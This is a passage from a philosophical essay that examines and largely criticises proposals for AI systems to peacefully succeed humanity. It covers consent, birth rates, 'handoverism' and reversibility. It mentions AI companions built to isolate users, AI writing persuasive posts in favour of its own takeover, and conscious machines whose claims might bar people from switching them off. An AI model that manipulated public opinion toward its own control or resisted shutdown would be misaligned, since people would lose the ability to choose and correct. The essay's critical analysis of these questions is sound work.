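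The driver can also give up only her own job, not the sixteen-year-old's hope of driving a bus one day. Similarly, people who have fewer children to make room for machines can surrender their own place, but not that of neighbours who want humanity to continue. They also can't speak for the children who will still be born during the decline. Those children will be particular people with claims of their own in a world their elders had planned to wind down.

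### Successors as insurance

Shiller would replace people who could have carried on, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would turn to successors only if humanity could not avoid extinction. They think humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so we should try to survive. But if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were slowly killing everyone, they think we should try to save some of that value by passing it on to successors.

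Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's habits and attitudes so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. They imagine some robots that copy particular people in this way and others that combine typical human traits. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think the machines could still preserve part of what matters by extending human knowledge and behaving well towards one another. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

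Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), compares this plan to an insurance policy and raises two doubts. The first is that the plan accepts extinction too soon, since the effort of building successors could go into preventing the disaster instead. Erler concedes, though, that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for failure. The second doubt concerns successors that lack consciousness. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as unaware sleepwalkers, even if we became brilliant pianists in that state. Few would, and a planet of such sleepwalkers, making discoveries that nobody experiences, does not seem worth much either. Erler thinks the plan would be far stronger if the successors were conscious.

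In one way this plan is closer to a true vacancy than Shiller's, because robots on an Earth that could no longer support people would not be using land that families wanted. But falling birth rates differ from a disaster such as a virus that makes extinction unavoidable, because a population with few births can recover as long as enough people are able and willing to have more children. Even at South Korea's recent birth rate, extinction would be centuries away, and nearly every generation before then could raise the birth rate. Anyone who treats today's birth rates as the disaster that calls for successors accepts extinction much too soon.

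### From *Mind Children* to the "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about such heirs in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked in 1994 whether robots would inherit the Earth. Erler names both as earlier sources of the idea that AI replacing us could be desirable. Robin Hanson borrowed Moravec's phrase for his 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which argues that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

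In 2026 journalists reported that the idea of AI succession was gaining ground among people who work on AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool. Vox reports that the organiser, Dan Faggella, called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner. As one guest paraphrased it, the host rejoiced that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and said that in future people would upload their minds to computers.

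Elon Musk wrote on X in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026).

The dinner host and the symposium's guests may want different things. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley want successors that are transformed versions of human beings, and reject ones that are separate from us. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind does not expect to be replaced. Erler calls extinction "benign" if our species disappears but its members carry on in another form. Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy of someone's mind would really be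 that person. Even if it would be, people can make this choice only for themselves, not for a neighbour who wants to stay human and have grandchildren.

### Is the absence of violence enough?

An occupied town may be quiet because its people are afraid or have given up, but few people would call that peace. AI succession is peaceful in a fuller sense only if nobody coerces anyone, people are free in practice to have children, and they agree to the succession and can stop or reverse it.

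Shiller's limits deal with the most obvious kinds of coercion, but *A gentle apocalypse*, a post on an online forum, describes a future in which no one even makes a threat. Each person lives in a private paradise of games and AI friends, and eventually finds other people tiresome because they have needs of their own. Having a baby feels about as urgent as a New Year's resolution to eat better, and humanity happily dies off. The post jokingly suggests that we could reassure ourselves by asking our AI to write convincing blog posts about why it isn't so bad if robots take over the world.

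Nobody has coerced people who simply prefer such a life. But if a company designs the AI friends to keep their users away from other people, or if the systems that are to take over also write most of what people read about whether to let them, then people are no longer making up their own minds, even though nobody is using force.

Readers of the post objected that many people would still want children, especially if robots changed the nappies. Even a small group with large families could eventually reverse the decline. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 belong to a community whose women have three children each, while women outside it have 0.9, and that children always follow their parents' customs. After four generations, the community would have about 416 members and the rest of the population about 334. The total would reach its lowest point, around 740, after five generations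 and be back above 10,000 after thirteen.

Real children often abandon their parents' customs, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that a succession that leaves everyone free may never be complete. Completing it would require stopping the community from having children, which would not be peaceful. Shiller could accept the community, since he allows for a token number of humans. But it would need more land in every generation, and artificial creatures would by then be using that land, so peace would last only as long as they made room for the community.

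### Real freedom to have children

Being free to have children takes more than a legal right. Ana and Tom always had that right but lacked a steady income. UNFPA's surveys suggest that many other people are in a similar position, so today's societies don't fully meet this condition, even without a plan for succession.

Shiller's plan could make it harder to meet. A government that accepted his argument might leave the right to have children untouched but stop building family homes, on the grounds that artificial creatures would make better use of the land. His principle calls for sacrifices only when the loss to us is "comparatively" low, but almost any loss will look low if it is compared with the benefits. Shiller himself points out that a perpetual utopia would go on benefiting every later generation, and a second child for Ana and Tom would seem insignificant beside that. To protect them,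 he has to rely on something outside the principle, and he does suggest that a right to reproductive autonomy may take precedence.

A country could meet the condition by making sure that people who want children can afford them. Even then, the population of a country like Sweden would probably shrink in the long run. That decline would reflect what people wanted for their own families, but it would not show that they wanted machines to take over the country.

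### Private decisions and a collective one

When a couple decides against a second child, they think about sleep, money, work and the size of their flat, and rarely about who will govern the country in 2200. Millions of these decisions can't fairly be counted as a national vote for succession, because nobody asked the couples about it.

Separate decisions can also produce an outcome that nearly everyone would have voted against. Suppose every household in a village starts driving to a cheaper supermarket, and the village shop closes. Each household wanted cheaper food, but most may also have wanted the shop to stay open. If the parish council had asked, they might each have agreed to pay a little to keep it. A collective decision lets people compare whole outcomes and agree to act only if others do too, which a couple can't do when deciding whether to have a child.

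Even if people decided together to let humanity shrink, they would not have decided who should take its place, just as someone who dies without a will has not left their house to whoever moves in first.

Americans have well under 2.1 children per woman, so their private choices are shrinking the next generation, but when asked, they largely oppose handing their place to machines. Blue Rose Research polled a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. The poll covers one country and did not ask about a succession that takes centuries, and opinions about something so unfamiliar may change, but it gives no support to the idea that people have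 quietly agreed to be succeeded by machines.

People in the AI industry appear to favour handing control to AI much more than everyone else does. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports this. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea in late 2026, though Williams doubts his denial. Handing over control is not the same as dying out, but it would also pass on humanity's role as decision-maker.

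If opinion did change, the reason would matter. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. People who adopt a belief to escape their dread have not weighed the alternatives, even if the belief turns out to be true. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats such an ideology as one way humanity could lose control, because people might willingly give up setting their own goals, as if joining a religion. In 2015 someone did try to found a religion called Way of the Future around an AI godhead, though it is not clear whether it lasted.

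How many people would have to agree is also unclear. Lavazza and Vilaça call this the main ethical problem for any replacement project, since universal agreement is out of reach. On the narrower question of what the successors should be like, they suggest that people could vote to let a well-trained algorithm decide. People who lose a majority vote usually accept the result because they may win the next one, but they would have no such chance after a completed succession, so a bare majority seems far too little. A fairer rule might let those who agree choose succession for themselves and leave everyone else enough land and power to carry on as before.

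### No generation agreed to its successors

Defenders of succession can reasonably reply that people in 1750 never voted to hand the world to us, and many of them would have been appalled by what we did with it. *A gentle apocalypse* similarly argues that our biological children also replace us, and are no more a continuation of us than a well-trained AI would be. If ordinary generations can succeed each other peacefully without anyone's agreement, defenders can ask why machines should need it.

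The reply does show that successors don't need our approval for how they live. If they did, every generation could forbid the next from changing its religion or music. Hanson wants to give our artificial descendants a freedom that most of us already think grown children should have.

But people in 1750 had no choice about being succeeded, because they were all going to die and only children could take their place. We would have a choice between human successors and artificial ones, so it would matter who made it. Almost anyone who raises, teaches or befriends a child helps to shape the next human generation. A few companies might design the artificial one, and most people would have about as much say in its values as they have in the design of their phones. So the reply is strong against people who want a veto over the future, but weaker against people who only want a say in whether to have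 artificial successors.

Each human generation so far has also left the question open for the next. Later generations can reverse nearly anything earlier ones decide, but only if people keep having children.

### Stopping and going back

Population falls more easily than it recovers. In the example of a hundred roles, the number of people dropped from 100 to 16 in two generations. If every woman from then on had three children, getting back to 100 would take a little over five generations, or about 150 years, so the people who changed their minds and started the recovery would not live to see it finished.

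People would also have to be able to take back control from the machines. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that after biological extinction nobody could change the choice of successors, and that a wrong choice could destroy the value it was meant to save. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule humanity but saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

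The employee's "cannot" describes what companies and governments seem willing to do, and that can change. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A slow succession would leave more time to act on that wish than a race between companies does. Machines could, for example, hold a public role for thirty years and lose it unless the next generation voted to renew the arrangement. People's acceptance would then mean something, because they could have refused. As another precaution, *Eigenism* recommends restricting AIs' autonomy until they have become part of a shared community.

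Shiller's own assumptions, however, make succession harder to reverse. If artificial creatures are conscious and resemble us in every way that matters morally, they can have complaints too. The No Complainants Claim covers anyone who exists, so a generation that switched them off or took back their land could be wronging them. We might therefore become less free to change our minds as soon as a large population of such creatures existed, perhaps centuries before the last human died. People could switch off Lavazza and Vilaça's unconscious robots without wronging them, but if Erler is right, those robots would make poor successors.
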